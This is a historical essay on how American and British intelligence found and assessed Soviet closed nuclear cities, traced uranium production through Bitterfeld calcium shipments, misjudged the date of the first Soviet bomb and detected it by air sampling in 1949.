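# How Western intelligence found and assessed Soviet closed cities and secret facilities

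## What the Soviet Union hid and what the West needed to know

After the Second World War the Soviet Union built its nuclear weapons in closed cities (ZATO, in the Russian acronym), which were fenced towns built around a secret plant or laboratory and left off public maps. Moscow did not officially acknowledge the nuclear ones until 1992. Missile and biological weapons facilities were similarly secret and often had only a postbox number for an address. For more than forty years American and British intelligence tried to find these places and assess what went on inside them. The Soviet security police kept out most Western agents, so intelligence analysts relied largely on indirect evidence such as intercepted letters, shipping papers, returning prisoners' memories, dust caught in air filters and photographs taken from high above.

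A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Six of the ten closed nuclear cities made one or both, and the other four designed or assembled warheads. The table takes its dates and functions from *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, an account of the contest from the Soviet side by the Russian-born physicist Bukharin. The CIA usually named a site after a nearby settlement.

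| Soviet postal name | Modern name | CIA name | Founded | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arzamas-16 | Sarov | Sarova | 1946 | Warhead design and assembly |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | Novouralsk | Verkh Neyvinsk | 1946 | Enriched uranium |
| Chelyabinsk-40 (later Chelyabinsk-65) | Ozersk | Kyshtym | 1947 | Plutonium, weapon components |
| Sverdlovsk-45 | Lesnoy | Nizhnyaya Tura | 1947 | Enriched uranium until the late 1950s, then warhead assembly |
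| Tomsk-7 | Seversk | Tomsk | 1949 | Plutonium, enriched uranium, weapon components |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Zheleznogorsk | Dodonovo | 1950 | Plutonium |
| Zlatoust-36 | Trekhgorny | Yuryuzan | 1952 | Warhead assembly |
| Penza-19 | Zarechny | Penza | 1955 | Warhead assembly |
| Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zelenogorsk | Zaozerniy | 1956 | Enriched uranium |
| Chelyabinsk-70 | Snezhinsk | Kasli | 1957 | Warhead design |

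Other histories put some of the founding dates a year or two earlier or later, depending on whether they count from the decree or from the first buildings. There is little dispute about what each site did. Podvig (2008) gives the same division of labour and adds that Penza-19 and Zlatoust-36 put weapons together from nuclear assemblies that other plants supplied.

### A plant beside a lake

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government put the bomb project under a Special Committee chaired by Lavrenti Beria, head of the NKVD. The NKVD was the security police (later the KGB) and also ran the labour camps. The first plutonium works, code-named Plant 817, needed a lot of cooling water, and in October the committee provisionally picked a site between the town of Kyshtym and the Ufa river.

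Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, proposed Lake Kyzyltash instead. In a letter to Beria of 14 November 1945, which Bukharin quotes at length, Kurchatov explained that the water in the cooling towers would reach about 80 °C and that the steam, heaviest in winter, would reveal the plant. A lake could absorb the heat without towers. The main argument against using a lake was that it makes a good landmark for enemy airmen, but Kurchatov answered that this part of the Urals has a great many lakes of similar shape.

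Kuznetsov (2009), in *История атомного проекта на Урале*, a history of the atomic project in the Urals, records that four days before the letter two senior officials had suggested a mothballed factory site on the Vyatka river, where building could start sooner. But on 30 November the committee chose the lake, even though officials had earlier marked that site down for being too close to settlements. The committee had put cover from the air ahead of remoteness on the ground, so the police had to make up for the site's lack of isolation.

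### The layers of secrecy

Soviet secrecy began with fences and restricted zones around the sites. Arzamas-16 covered 232 square kilometres inside a double fence. This area contained the workers' town, a lot of forest, and isolated technical areas with armed patrols and their own double or triple fences. Outside the fence was a permit zone, where every resident needed a passport and a permit and nobody else could stay even one night. Outsiders could not even pick mushrooms there. Around Plant 817, according to Kuznetsov, the planned zone had a radius of 25 kilometres and included 99 settlements. About 96,000 people lived in it, and the authorities listed 2,939 of them for removal. Nearly a fifth of the household heads and single people on that list were considered suspect because foreign troops had freed them from captivity or camps. The government also banned all flights overhead.

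Soviet officials also hid the names of cities and plants. In 1947 they erased Sarov from every map and document. Bukharin, Cochran and Norris (1999), in *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities*, explain that the postal names came from cities 50 to 100 kilometres away, so an address such as Arzamas-16 led an outsider only to the right region. Each plant also had different cover names for different kinds of correspondence, and these changed occasionally. Plant 817, for example, was also "Base-10", "Object 817" and "Military Unit 04219". The Moscow directorate that ran the project appeared in the open press as the "Ministry of Agricultural Machine Building". A foreign analyst who found several of these names could easily mistake one plant for three.

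Codewords hid the work itself. Plutonium became "ametil" and uranium "kremnil", engineers wrote "oxidation" for a chain reaction, and doctors recorded radiation sickness as "vegetovascular dystonia", a vague nervous and circulatory complaint. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) traces both the physical isolation and the coded language of the closed cities to the Gulag, the Soviet labour-camp system.

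New residents agreed in writing not to reveal the names of nearby towns, rivers or lakes, or the route they had taken there. Censors read all their mail, and they could not make private telephone calls to the outside. At first they could leave only on business or, in rare cases, for a medical or family emergency. By 1954 plant directors could let selected workers take a holiday elsewhere, although anyone who spent it inside the fence earned a bonus of half a month's pay. Day passes became generally available in 1957.

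The builders were harder to control, because there were so many of them and they moved on. Bukharin counts at least 15 labour camps that supported nuclear construction, with more than 20,000 prisoners at Chelyabinsk-40 in late 1947 and over 27,000 at Krasnoyarsk-26 in 1953. The security police had a policy of sending only prisoners with at least three years left to serve. When a project ended, the prisoners went to the Arctic camps of Vorkuta to finish their terms, and after release to the far north or Central Asia. Some of them got permission to return to central Russia, but not until 1955. Former prisoners also went as hired labour to Dalstroy, the mining and construction trust in the far north-east, which housed them apart from its other workers. Soldiers who had worked on the sites signed 25-year promises of silence.

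The German and Austrian specialists who joined the programme after the war posed a greater security risk, since most of them would one day go home. Moscow concentrated them at laboratories under the security police, such as one at Sukhumi on the Black Sea, and barred them from direct work on weapons. Before repatriation they had to spend two years in a cooling-off period so that their knowledge would be out of date. They still supplied much of the West's first information on Soviet sites, people and technical choices. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt described piecing together the early programme from traces of them and other scraps of information. They were among the first returnees from the USSR whom Western services questioned, a group that also included German prisoners of war and ethnic Germans.

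Secrecy was looser in practice than the rules required. Kuznetsov found that staff had thrown valuable papers into dustbins, and that a convict had worked for a long time in the secret-documents section of the construction project at Sverdlovsk-44. Elsewhere, officials took secrecy too far. General Tkachenko, the government's representative at Plant 817, insisted on banning holiday parades because a spy might count the marchers, estimate the size of the workforce and work out the plant's capacity.

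### Four questions

Tkachenko's imaginary spy knew where the plant was and what it made, and lacked only a figure for its output. Real analysts had to answer four questions about any site: where it was, what it did, how much it made, and when a weapon would be ready. Answering one question often left the next unanswered.

Secret sites were hard to find in a country of 22 million square kilometres, and even after one was found, its purpose could remain unknown for years. Washington knew by 1959 that Sverdlovsk-45 existed but learned its purpose only later. Some secret plants were also outside the closed cities. One uranium enrichment plant was in the open city of Angarsk, and factories in Moscow, Novosibirsk and elsewhere made the non-nuclear parts of warheads. From outside, these factories looked much like other industry, and Bukharin doubts that the CIA knew of them in the 1960s.

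The output of plutonium and enriched uranium mattered because it limited how many warheads the Soviet Union could build. Analysts could estimate that number if they knew the total stock of each material and roughly how much of it went into a warhead. An error in either figure would make the estimate wrong.

In the 1940s, the West most urgently needed to know when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb. That depended on a series of steps that no government could skip. At Chelyabinsk-40, the first reactor started on 19 June 1948, and the plant that extracted its plutonium started on 22 December. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, fourteen months after the reactor started and, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, nearly three years sooner than American experts had predicted. Smith recalls in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science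 and Technology* that policymakers in the 1950s wanted to know how advanced Soviet weapons were and whether they could reach the United States. Technical collection became the main way to answer these questions because ordinary spies could do so little in police states.

### What the plants consume and emit

Technical collection works only if a facility has a signature, a physical trace that shows what it does, such as power lines, cooling water, fallout or purchases. The two most important processes in the early Soviet programme both had large signatures.

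A production reactor is run mainly to make plutonium for weapons. The Soviet design was a stack of very pure graphite with channels for uranium fuel. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases heat and neutrons. Some of the neutrons split more atoms and keep the reaction going, while others are absorbed by the far more common uranium-238, which turns into plutonium over the following days. A reactor that produces more heat therefore also makes more plutonium. Plant 817 was designed to make 100 grams of plutonium a day, and Bukharin and colleagues give its first reactor an initial power of 100 megawatts of heat. That is one gram per megawatt per day, a ratio that holds roughly for any reactor of this type.

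A 100-megawatt reactor needs about a third of a cubic metre of cooling water every second to carry away its heat, if the water enters at 10 °C and leaves at Kurchatov's figure of 80 °C. Soviet engineers later raised the same reactor's power to 530 megawatts. That would have increased both its plutonium output and the heat going into the lake about fivefold, without adding a new reactor building that photographs could show.

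The spent fuel then goes to a radiochemical plant, where workers dissolve it in acid to separate the plutonium. This step releases radioactive gases, which the wind can carry across borders, and leaves large amounts of liquid waste. The plant at Chelyabinsk-40 discharged 78 million cubic metres of contaminated waste into the Techa river between 1948 and 1956. A reactor programme also has to buy or make unusual materials in bulk, including pure graphite, uranium metal and the chemicals for refining it.

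Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which splits easily, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to the roughly 90 per cent a weapon needs. In gaseous diffusion, the first method the Soviet Union used on a large scale, machines pump uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. Molecules with the lighter uranium pass through slightly faster. The two kinds of molecule have masses of 349 and 352 units, and their speeds differ by the square root of that ratio, or only about 0.4 per cent. Even with perfect barriers, reaching weapons grade takes some 1,700 passes in a row, and every pass needs compressors.

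The result is an enormous demand for electricity. By 1953 Sverdlovsk-44 had 15,000 machines drawing 250 megawatts, nearly all of which ended up as waste heat. The planners had picked the site partly because it already had a railway, power lines and two deep artificial lakes for cooling. Very little radioactivity escapes from such a plant, so distant air filters are of small use against it, and an analyst has to look for the power lines, switchyards, cooling channels and very long buildings. (Gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity, remove most of this signature.)

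A plant's electricity use is a much better guide to what it does than to how much it makes. According to figures collected by Bukharin and colleagues, the first diffusion plant at Sverdlovsk-44 used 50 megawatts, and a second, connected to it in 1951, brought the total to 125. Power use had grown 2.5-fold, but enrichment capacity had grown about sixfold because the newer machinery was more efficient. An analyst who measured the power exactly but assumed that efficiency hadn't changed would have estimated the total capacity at less than half its true value.

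Warhead laboratories and assembly plants have weaker signatures. They don't need a reactor-sized flow of cooling water or an exceptional supply of power, so their visible features are mostly storage bunkers, rail spurs and buildings banked with earth to contain explosions. At Krasnoyarsk-26 the builders put the reactors 200 to 250 metres underground, inside a mountain, which hid the reactor halls but did not reduce the need for cooling water. Security fences were also a signature. The cleared perimeter of a closed city is often easy to see in photographs from Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellites.

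### The organisations

Several American and British offices shared the work. AFOAT-1, a US Air Force office later renamed AFTAC, ran the long-range detection of nuclear tests. The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence, founded around the start of 1949, studied Soviet science and weapons technology, including the atomic programme. The British atomic intelligence section was part of the Ministry of Supply's Division of Atomic Energy and exchanged information with the Americans. From late 1950, the American agencies set out their agreed judgements in National Intelligence Estimates.

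The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for forecasting the first Soviet bomb. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), ORE had cut itself off from nearly everyone in defence and foreign policy, and every investigation had condemned its performance. The CIA abolished it in late 1950.

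## Calcium shipments, German scientists and the wrong forecast of the first bomb, 1945 to 1949

The first good clues to the Soviet bomb programme came from Germany. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. Riehl had made uranium metal for the German atomic project at the Auergesellschaft company near Berlin. Four days after Hiroshima, word came from London that Gustav Hertz had flown to Moscow about a month earlier. Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, had discovered the gaseous diffusion method of enrichment. Manfred von Ardenne, Germany's leading builder of particle accelerators, and the physical chemist Max Vollmer also went to the Soviet Union.

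Soviet officers were recruiting hundreds of Germans and Austrians for many different programmes, so Western officers first had to work out who had gone into atomic work. By the end of 1945, Lowenhaupt recalls, they could list well over a hundred technicians, grouped around a few good scientists. The Western officers knew what each group's leader was good at, but not where the groups were or what the Soviets wanted from them.

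In February 1946 American agents in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that Hertz, von Ardenne and Vollmer were on the Black Sea coast near Sukhumi. The scientists had done no work there by early November, because builders were still putting up their houses and laboratories. Analysts still did not know where Riehl was. His team's letters home all gave the same return address, Post Box 1037P, Moscow, which showed only that the group was still together. Then Riehl sent his former secretary a letter postmarked 7 October 1946 in Elektrostal, a steel town about 60 kilometres east of Moscow.

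The German physicist Adolf Krebs explained what Riehl was doing at Elektrostal. Soviet officers had flown Krebs to Moscow without his consent for what amounted to a job interview. He met several colonels and a general of the security police, then visited Riehl, who was "segregating uranium on a production scale" in electric furnaces. Krebs declined the job, but the Russians still let him go home to East Germany. He fled west for fear of reprisals, in 1946 according to Steury and in early 1947 according to Lowenhaupt. He also reported that Hertz's group was working on isotope separation and Vollmer's on heavy water, which some reactors use in place of graphite. After several such defections, the security police stopped telling East Germans anything about the scientists and censored all the scientists' letters, although British analysts later learned a lot from the censored letters.

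A search of the files on Elektrostal then turned up a British report that three carloads of uranium ore had gone there from the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia. All this suggested that Riehl was making uranium metal, but did not show how much.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The evidence on quantity came from a chemical works. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* gives an insider's account of the case. He worked at the time in the foreign intelligence section of the Manhattan District, the American bomb project. Early in 1947 the section moved as a unit to the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA later that year.

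In December 1946 a chemical engineer came forward in Berlin and reported that the former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, had just started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Every afternoon trucks took the calcium to Berlin in boxes marked for Zaporozhe in Ukraine. The engineer wrongly believed it served as a "slowing agent" in making atomic explosives. The Americans could guess its real purpose, because Riehl's old company had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal.

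Calcium also had ordinary uses, so the analysts had to rule those out. They cabled Germany and London to ask for interviews with every Bitterfeld engineer who had fled west or would sell information. By mid-January 1947 they knew that the Russians wanted 30 tons a month, so pure that the plant would have to distil it. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of 95 per cent pure calcium, which manufacturers used to clear traces of gas from radio tubes, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. Only two American firms made the metal, and they produced three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. (Steury gives this as total American production, but Lowenhaupt's figure leaves out atomic uses.) The Soviet order came to 360 tons a year, at least 70 times the American output for non-atomic uses.

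The calcium's purity was even harder to explain by ordinary industrial use. Impurities in calcium can end up in the uranium, and even a trace of boron, the most harmful of them, can absorb enough neutrons to stop a reactor. Frank Spedding, a metallurgy expert at the Ames laboratory in Iowa, supplied the American limits for atomic-grade calcium. The Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium, a purity that bearing makers would not have needed. In mid-1947 a Bitterfeld engineer who had already sold his research papers to the British sold them again to the Americans, along with samples of the metal. Spedding tested the samples and found that the distilled calcium met American atomic standards.

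The calcium's destination was still unclear. The first boxes were marked Zaporozhe, but that turned out to be where parts of a dismantled magnesium plant were going. Other informants named Leningrad, Magnitogorsk, Kiev and Dzerzhinsk. The owners of the Bitterfeld plant also kept changing the names of the firm and its customers on the paperwork. But an American source with access to the firm's records produced papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left Bitterfeld for Post Box 3, Elektrostal, on 26 July 1947. Both calcium and uranium ore were now arriving there by the carload, so Elektrostal had to be a factory, not just a laboratory for Riehl.

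The British then placed their own agent in the calcium operation, and the agent sent out monthly figures listing the shipments box by box. By 1948, Lowenhaupt writes, the British knew as much about the technical side of Bitterfeld as the Russians did. Almost no information came out about the shipments once they crossed the Soviet border. Until mid-1950, only one more informant on Elektrostal reached the West, and he mostly confirmed what the analysts had already worked out.

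Both governments also tried to use what they knew to slow the Soviet programme. The American command in Germany stopped shipments of vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone, because Bitterfeld was short of both. In 1948 Eric Welsh, who led the British atomic intelligence section, suggested poisoning the calcium with boron. Routine tests might have detected ordinary boron, so the Americans lent him enriched boron that would work in a tiny dose. They had raised its share of boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, from the natural 20 per cent to nearly 90. But Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for about a year from July 1948, and Welsh's agent lost his nerve. The Soviet test made the plan pointless, and the boron went back to America.

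### From calcium to uranium

Calcium frees uranium by taking away the elements bound to it. For uranium fluoride, the reaction is UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂. The analysts did not yet know whether Riehl started from the fluoride or the oxide, but either way each uranium atom needs two calcium atoms. A uranium atom weighs 238 units and two calcium atoms weigh 80, so a ton of calcium can free at most about 2.97 tons of uranium, and thirty tons at most about 89.

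The analysts estimated that the calcium would yield 60 tons of uranium. That much uranium requires only 20 tons of calcium, so their estimate left a third of the calcium for losses and for the excess needed to complete the reaction. Distillation losses used up part of this allowance. Bitterfeld engineers also designed calcium plants for the Soviet Union. By Lowenhaupt's figures, 30 tons of raw calcium at these plants became 25 tons after distillation, enough for 50 to 60 tons of uranium.

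Sixty tons of calcium a month is 720 tons a year. In a report of 1 June 1947 the analysts took this to mean that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, like two of those at Hanford, the American plutonium works. By 1949 they had estimated the fuel requirement in more detail. Two such reactors would use about 500 tons of uranium a year, plus 200 tons for the first loading. Each ton would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, or 100 to 200 kilograms a year in total. The rule of one gram per megawatt per day gives about 180 kilograms, so the figures were at least consistent with each other.

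### The uranium-ore assumption

In the same June 1947 report, however, the analysts judged that the Soviet Union could not carry out a project of this size because it did not have enough uranium. They estimated that it had 514 tons of uranium oxide in stock and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At 60 tons a month, the reserves would last about three years. They concluded that the programme was going badly and that the Russians had made only enough metal for a very small pilot reactor.

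Analysts trusted the ore figure because it came from prewar geological surveys, which seemed scientifically sound. The Soviet Union had no high-grade ore, which American analysts defined as at least half uranium, and often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. The United States and Britain were also buying up uranium in other countries through their joint Combined Development Trust, and from April 1946 they restricted exports of equipment that might help to process it.

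Low-grade ore makes uranium more expensive, but a government that badly wants a bomb can pay for the extra mining and processing. To get 60 tons of uranium, a country needs 120 tons of ore at 50 per cent, or 6,000 tons at 1 per cent. Steury writes that the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946. Western analysts had no direct evidence of these mines, although they knew from Krebs that the Russians had a German mining expert prospecting near Tashkent. Their estimate made no real allowance for what such prospectors might find.

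In July 1948, after new reports and talks with geologists, the CIA told President Truman that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had supposed, but six months later it decided that the information did not justify changing the estimates. By mid-1949 the estimates based on calcium and on ore conflicted. The analysts believed that the Russians had a stock of 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. They settled on a smaller programme, with either one 250-megawatt graphite reactor or a heavy-water reactor.

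The calcium was the better guide to the size of the programme. In 1956 the CIA learned that the first Soviet production reactor had started at only 100 megawatts but that others had soon followed, bringing the total to perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. Lowenhaupt thought the analysts had missed an even better clue in the plans for the Soviet calcium works, which included an option to double the supply of raw material.

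### The forecasts

The ore estimate also pushed back the expected date of the first bomb. The table gives the main forecasts, as reported in *The Principal Uncertainty* (Steury and Houghton, 2013).

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
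| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Russians were using one particular method | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days after the last of these forecasts. Steury remarks that they had become more precise and less accurate. On 20 September, ORE issued another paper that still predicted mid-1953. By then, most of the American experts studying radioactive dust from AFOAT-1's air filters had already concluded that it came from a bomb.

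ORE produced the first of these forecasts, but Houghton found that an interagency committee had taken over the job by the end of 1947. The CIA provided its chairman and staff, and the armed services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission sent members. The July 1949 forecast, for example, is the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949). The 24 August forecast has a serial number from the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence. Histories usually attribute the forecasts to ORE, and it took most of the blame for the later ones.

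The analysts based their earliest dates for a Soviet bomb on the American timetable. The first American reactor, a small experimental one in Chicago, started in December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded about 31 months later, in July 1945. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just reached the Chicago stage. Adding 31 months gives January 1950, the date they called the "absolute lower limit".

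The first Soviet research reactor started in Moscow on 25 December 1946. At the American pace of 31 months from reactor to bomb, the first Soviet test would have come in late July 1949, about a month before it did. The American pace was therefore nearly right, perhaps partly by luck, but the analysts counted from a date about five months too late. The dates give little support to Steury's argument that American experience was a poor guide because it left out what the Soviet side gained from published information, espionage, German scientists and knowing that a bomb would work.

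The analysts had a clue from Bitterfeld to when the first Soviet reactor had really started. In November 1946 the Russians sent the plant purity limits calculated from theory, and in February 1947 they sent much more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realised that the new limits came from experience with the Moscow reactor. At the time, the analysts thought the Russians had been taking measurements on a small mock-up that could not sustain a chain reaction. They continued to believe that the first Soviet reactor had started in mid to late 1947, and they based their earliest date for a bomb on that.

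Analysts could also have inferred the type of production reactor from the purity limits. Heavy-water reactors tolerate far more impurities than graphite ones, so fuel this pure suggested a graphite reactor. The CIA knew that the Russians could make heavy water on a large scale but, according to the Wilson Center, did not know that they had chosen graphite for making plutonium. Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody drew the conclusion. His explanation is that the Americans had used their own very pure uranium in a heavy-water research reactor and assumed that the Russians might do the same.

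### Why the forecasts were wrong

A month after the test, Willard Machle, head of the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence, complained to his director of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence". Steury thinks Machle meant the ore estimates, and argues that the analysts had good information but did not put it together. He suggests that many of them were scientists who preferred hard data to reports from secret sources. The Bitterfeld case strongly supports this view, because the reports were detailed and timely, and analysts could check them against wartime aerial photographs of the plant.

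Machle's memo is weaker evidence for it than Steury suggests. In Houghton's longer summary, Machle also blames the CIA's covert collectors for failing to get scientific intelligence and other agencies for refusing to accept the CIA as coordinator. Machle was in charge of analysts, so he had a reason to blame others. But there was a gap in collection, since nobody had reported the reactor that started in Moscow in December 1946. Steury also points out that none of ORE's roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. This is less damning than it sounds, because from December 1947 the interagency committee reported on the bomb about every six months.

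Lowenhaupt blamed hubris, his own included. He and his colleagues never considered that the Russians might have sound engineering reasons for ordering so much calcium, and that their own ore figures might be too low. Plenty of powerful Americans had an even lower opinion of Soviet abilities. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said after the war that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years. An executive at Union Carbide, which ran the American gaseous diffusion plant, thought that the Russians would take at least ten years to build one without American knowledge. Many of the project's scientists disagreed, partly because they had known Soviet physicists before the war. In June 1945 a committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck gave the Soviet Union three or four years at most. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that October that it might take six, according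 to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*

The official forecast was too late mainly because intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium ore. Contempt for Soviet science was common, but the analysts were much less dismissive than Groves, whose figure would have put the first bomb in the 1960s. British intelligence made the same argument about uranium supply and in July 1948 forecast a bomb by January 1951, which was closer but still well over a year late.

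Houghton attributes the wrong forecast mainly to how intelligence was organised. During the war Groves controlled all American atomic intelligence, and his teams correctly found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Afterwards the government divided this work among rival agencies. By late 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission had its own intelligence division, which withheld information even when the CIA asked for it. The chemist in charge of the CIA's scientific branch could not get the authority or staff he needed, and he resigned in October 1948.

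Houghton later made the same case in a book, *The Nuclear Spies*, but Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues find it unconvincing in *Book Review Roundtable*. One of the reviewers, Timothy McDonnell, argues that the Americans learned the truth about Germany because they invaded it and could question its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner objects that centralisation helps only if better estimates already exist somewhere in the system, and Houghton's own evidence suggests that they didn't. Nancy Gallagher adds that a central office under Groves would probably have shared his prejudices. She and Rovner think that excluding independent scientists did more harm.

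The Bitterfeld case supports the reviewers. Groves's old intelligence section had moved to the new agency intact, and the calcium figures were not lost between agencies. The section's analysts included both the calcium and the ore figures in one report and chose the wrong set. A more powerful central office might have brought in more information, but it's hard to see why it would have made them choose differently.

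The analysts also knew very little about Soviet espionage. They believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviet programme, and that a shortage of ore would cancel out any advantage it did bring. Steury finds the first belief still present in an estimate of July 1950, five months after the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Historians still disagree about how much time the stolen information saved, and Jackson and colleagues think Houghton understates it. Knowing about the espionage would have given the analysts good reason to expect the Russians to keep up with the American pace, which they had treated as the worst case in June 1947, though it would not have revealed when the first Soviet reactor started.

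## Air sampling and the detection of Soviet nuclear tests, 1947 to 1963

By the spring of 1949, American aircraft were already searching for debris from a Soviet nuclear test, although the official forecast for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide because its heat turns the bomb into vapour, which cools into fine radioactive particles that the wind carries across borders. Aircraft can collect some of this bomb material on filters.

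In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who ran the Central Intelligence Group, wrote to Groves proposing that the group coordinate the work of watching for foreign tests. Northrup and Rock, two members of the detection programme's technical staff, recalled the exchange in a 1966 article for the CIA's classified journal. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* gives most of the credit to Lewis Strauss, a former banker on the Atomic Energy Commission, who found out in April 1947 that nobody was keeping watch. By then Vandenberg had asked the other agencies to form a committee, and Strauss mattered more as a lobbyist than as the source of the idea. He told James Forrestal, the Navy secretary, that if the armed services did nothing, the commission would have to ask Congress for its own planes, and Congress would learn there had been no monitoring.

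In the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), the committee thought a full network of listening stations, seismographs and sampling aircraft would take about two years to build. Sampling flights could start at once, and the committee wanted them to, because nobody could recognise bomb debris without knowing how radioactive the air normally was.

On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Two days later they became the independent US Air Force. The directive came with no money or priority, but the new service had nearly two years to prepare before the first Soviet test.

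### The Sandstone trials

Many experts doubted that the system would work. In December 1947 a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, expressed "grave doubts" that suitable instruments and techniques existed. Oppenheimer thought the debris from a bomb exploded at high altitude would be too fine and too thinly spread to catch. But in March 1948 Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a young Boston firm that made radiation instruments, calculated that the hot vapour from an explosion would condense into particles large enough to collect.

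The Air Force could check this within weeks, because the United States was about to explode three bombs at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific in Operation Sandstone. Aircrews flew 466 sampling sorties, according to Gordin's *To Catch a Bug* (2009). Other teams tried many other methods, including pointing telescopes at the moon in case it reflected the flash. The table gives the main results, most of them from the US Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948).

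| Method | Range in the trials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound waves in the air | 1,600 to 2,700 km | Too little known about how sound travels in the upper atmosphere |
| Seismographs | Up to 800 km | No sure way to tell an explosion from a small earthquake |
| Radiation counters on the ground | About 1,000 km | Little debris reaches the ground farther away |
| Paper filters on B-29 aircraft | Thousands of kilometres | The aircraft has to meet the debris cloud |
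| Rainwater | Thousands of kilometres | The cloud has to pass over the station while it rains |

Filters also had the advantage of providing samples for chemical analysis, which the Air Force concluded was the only way to prove beyond question that an explosion was atomic. The Sandstone debris included tiny, perfect metal spheres, visible under the microscope, much as Henriques had expected.

The argument over money continued after the trials. AFOAT-1 asked for $30 million for research in the 1949 fiscal year. The Research and Development Board controlled military research budgets, and its committee on atomic energy, led by Oppenheimer, would pay only for work on debris and for studies of how to tell explosions from earthquakes. The committee saw little promise in acoustic detection. AFOAT-1 reduced its programme to $12 million and then to $6 million.

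An interim air-sampling network was running by the spring of 1949. WB-29s, which were B-29 bombers converted for weather reconnaissance, flew regularly from Alaska to the North Pole and to Japan, across the path of air moving east from the Soviet Union. Every three hours the crew, who had not been told what the filters were for, depressurised the aircraft and put a new sheet of filter paper, about 23 by 56 centimetres, into a holder on the outside.

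### Alert 112

Technicians measured each filter after landing. Any count above a set threshold triggered an alert, and AFOAT-1 treated every alert as a possible Soviet test. The first 111 alerts were false, though they gave Tracerlab plenty of practice. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, attributes them to natural events, and Gordin mentions radioactive dust from volcanoes. Northrup and Rock report that some of the aircraft also caused confusion because they were still contaminated from flying through the clouds at Eniwetok.

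On Saturday 3 September 1949 a WB-29 landed in Alaska after a flight from Japan. One of its filters, exposed for three hours at about 5,500 metres, gave 85 counts a minute. The alert threshold was 50, lowered from 100 on 1 August. AFOAT-1 would probably have noticed the flight even under the old threshold, because a second filter gave 153.

The filters took three days to reach Tracerlab's new laboratory in Berkeley, California, on ordinary flights. Meanwhile, the Alaska station kept measuring the first filter, and AFOAT-1's staff in Washington plotted how fast its radioactivity fell. As they added points, the decay looked increasingly like that of fresh fission products, the fragments of split atoms. A chart from Friday's intelligence briefing had given 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test.

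On Monday an aircraft from Guam collected a sample that measured 1,000 counts a minute. At 3:30 on Wednesday morning Tracerlab telephoned to report barium and cerium, and before nine it had also found molybdenum. The amounts were all far too large for a natural event.

The CIA was still cautious. On 9 September its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, listed four possible causes of the radioactivity in *Report of Surveilance* (1949): an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcanic eruption north of Japan a week earlier, gases from the American plant at Hanford that had drifted west and come back, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet atomic plant.

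Between 3 and 16 September the Air Force flew 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. It collected more than 500 radioactive samples, of which 167 gave over 1,000 counts a minute. On 10 September the Americans warned the British that the air mass was about to pass north of Scotland. Britain's next regularly scheduled sampling flight was not until 14 September, so it sent up extra flights. These collected as much as 20 times the radioactivity that British filters had caught from any Sandstone explosion.

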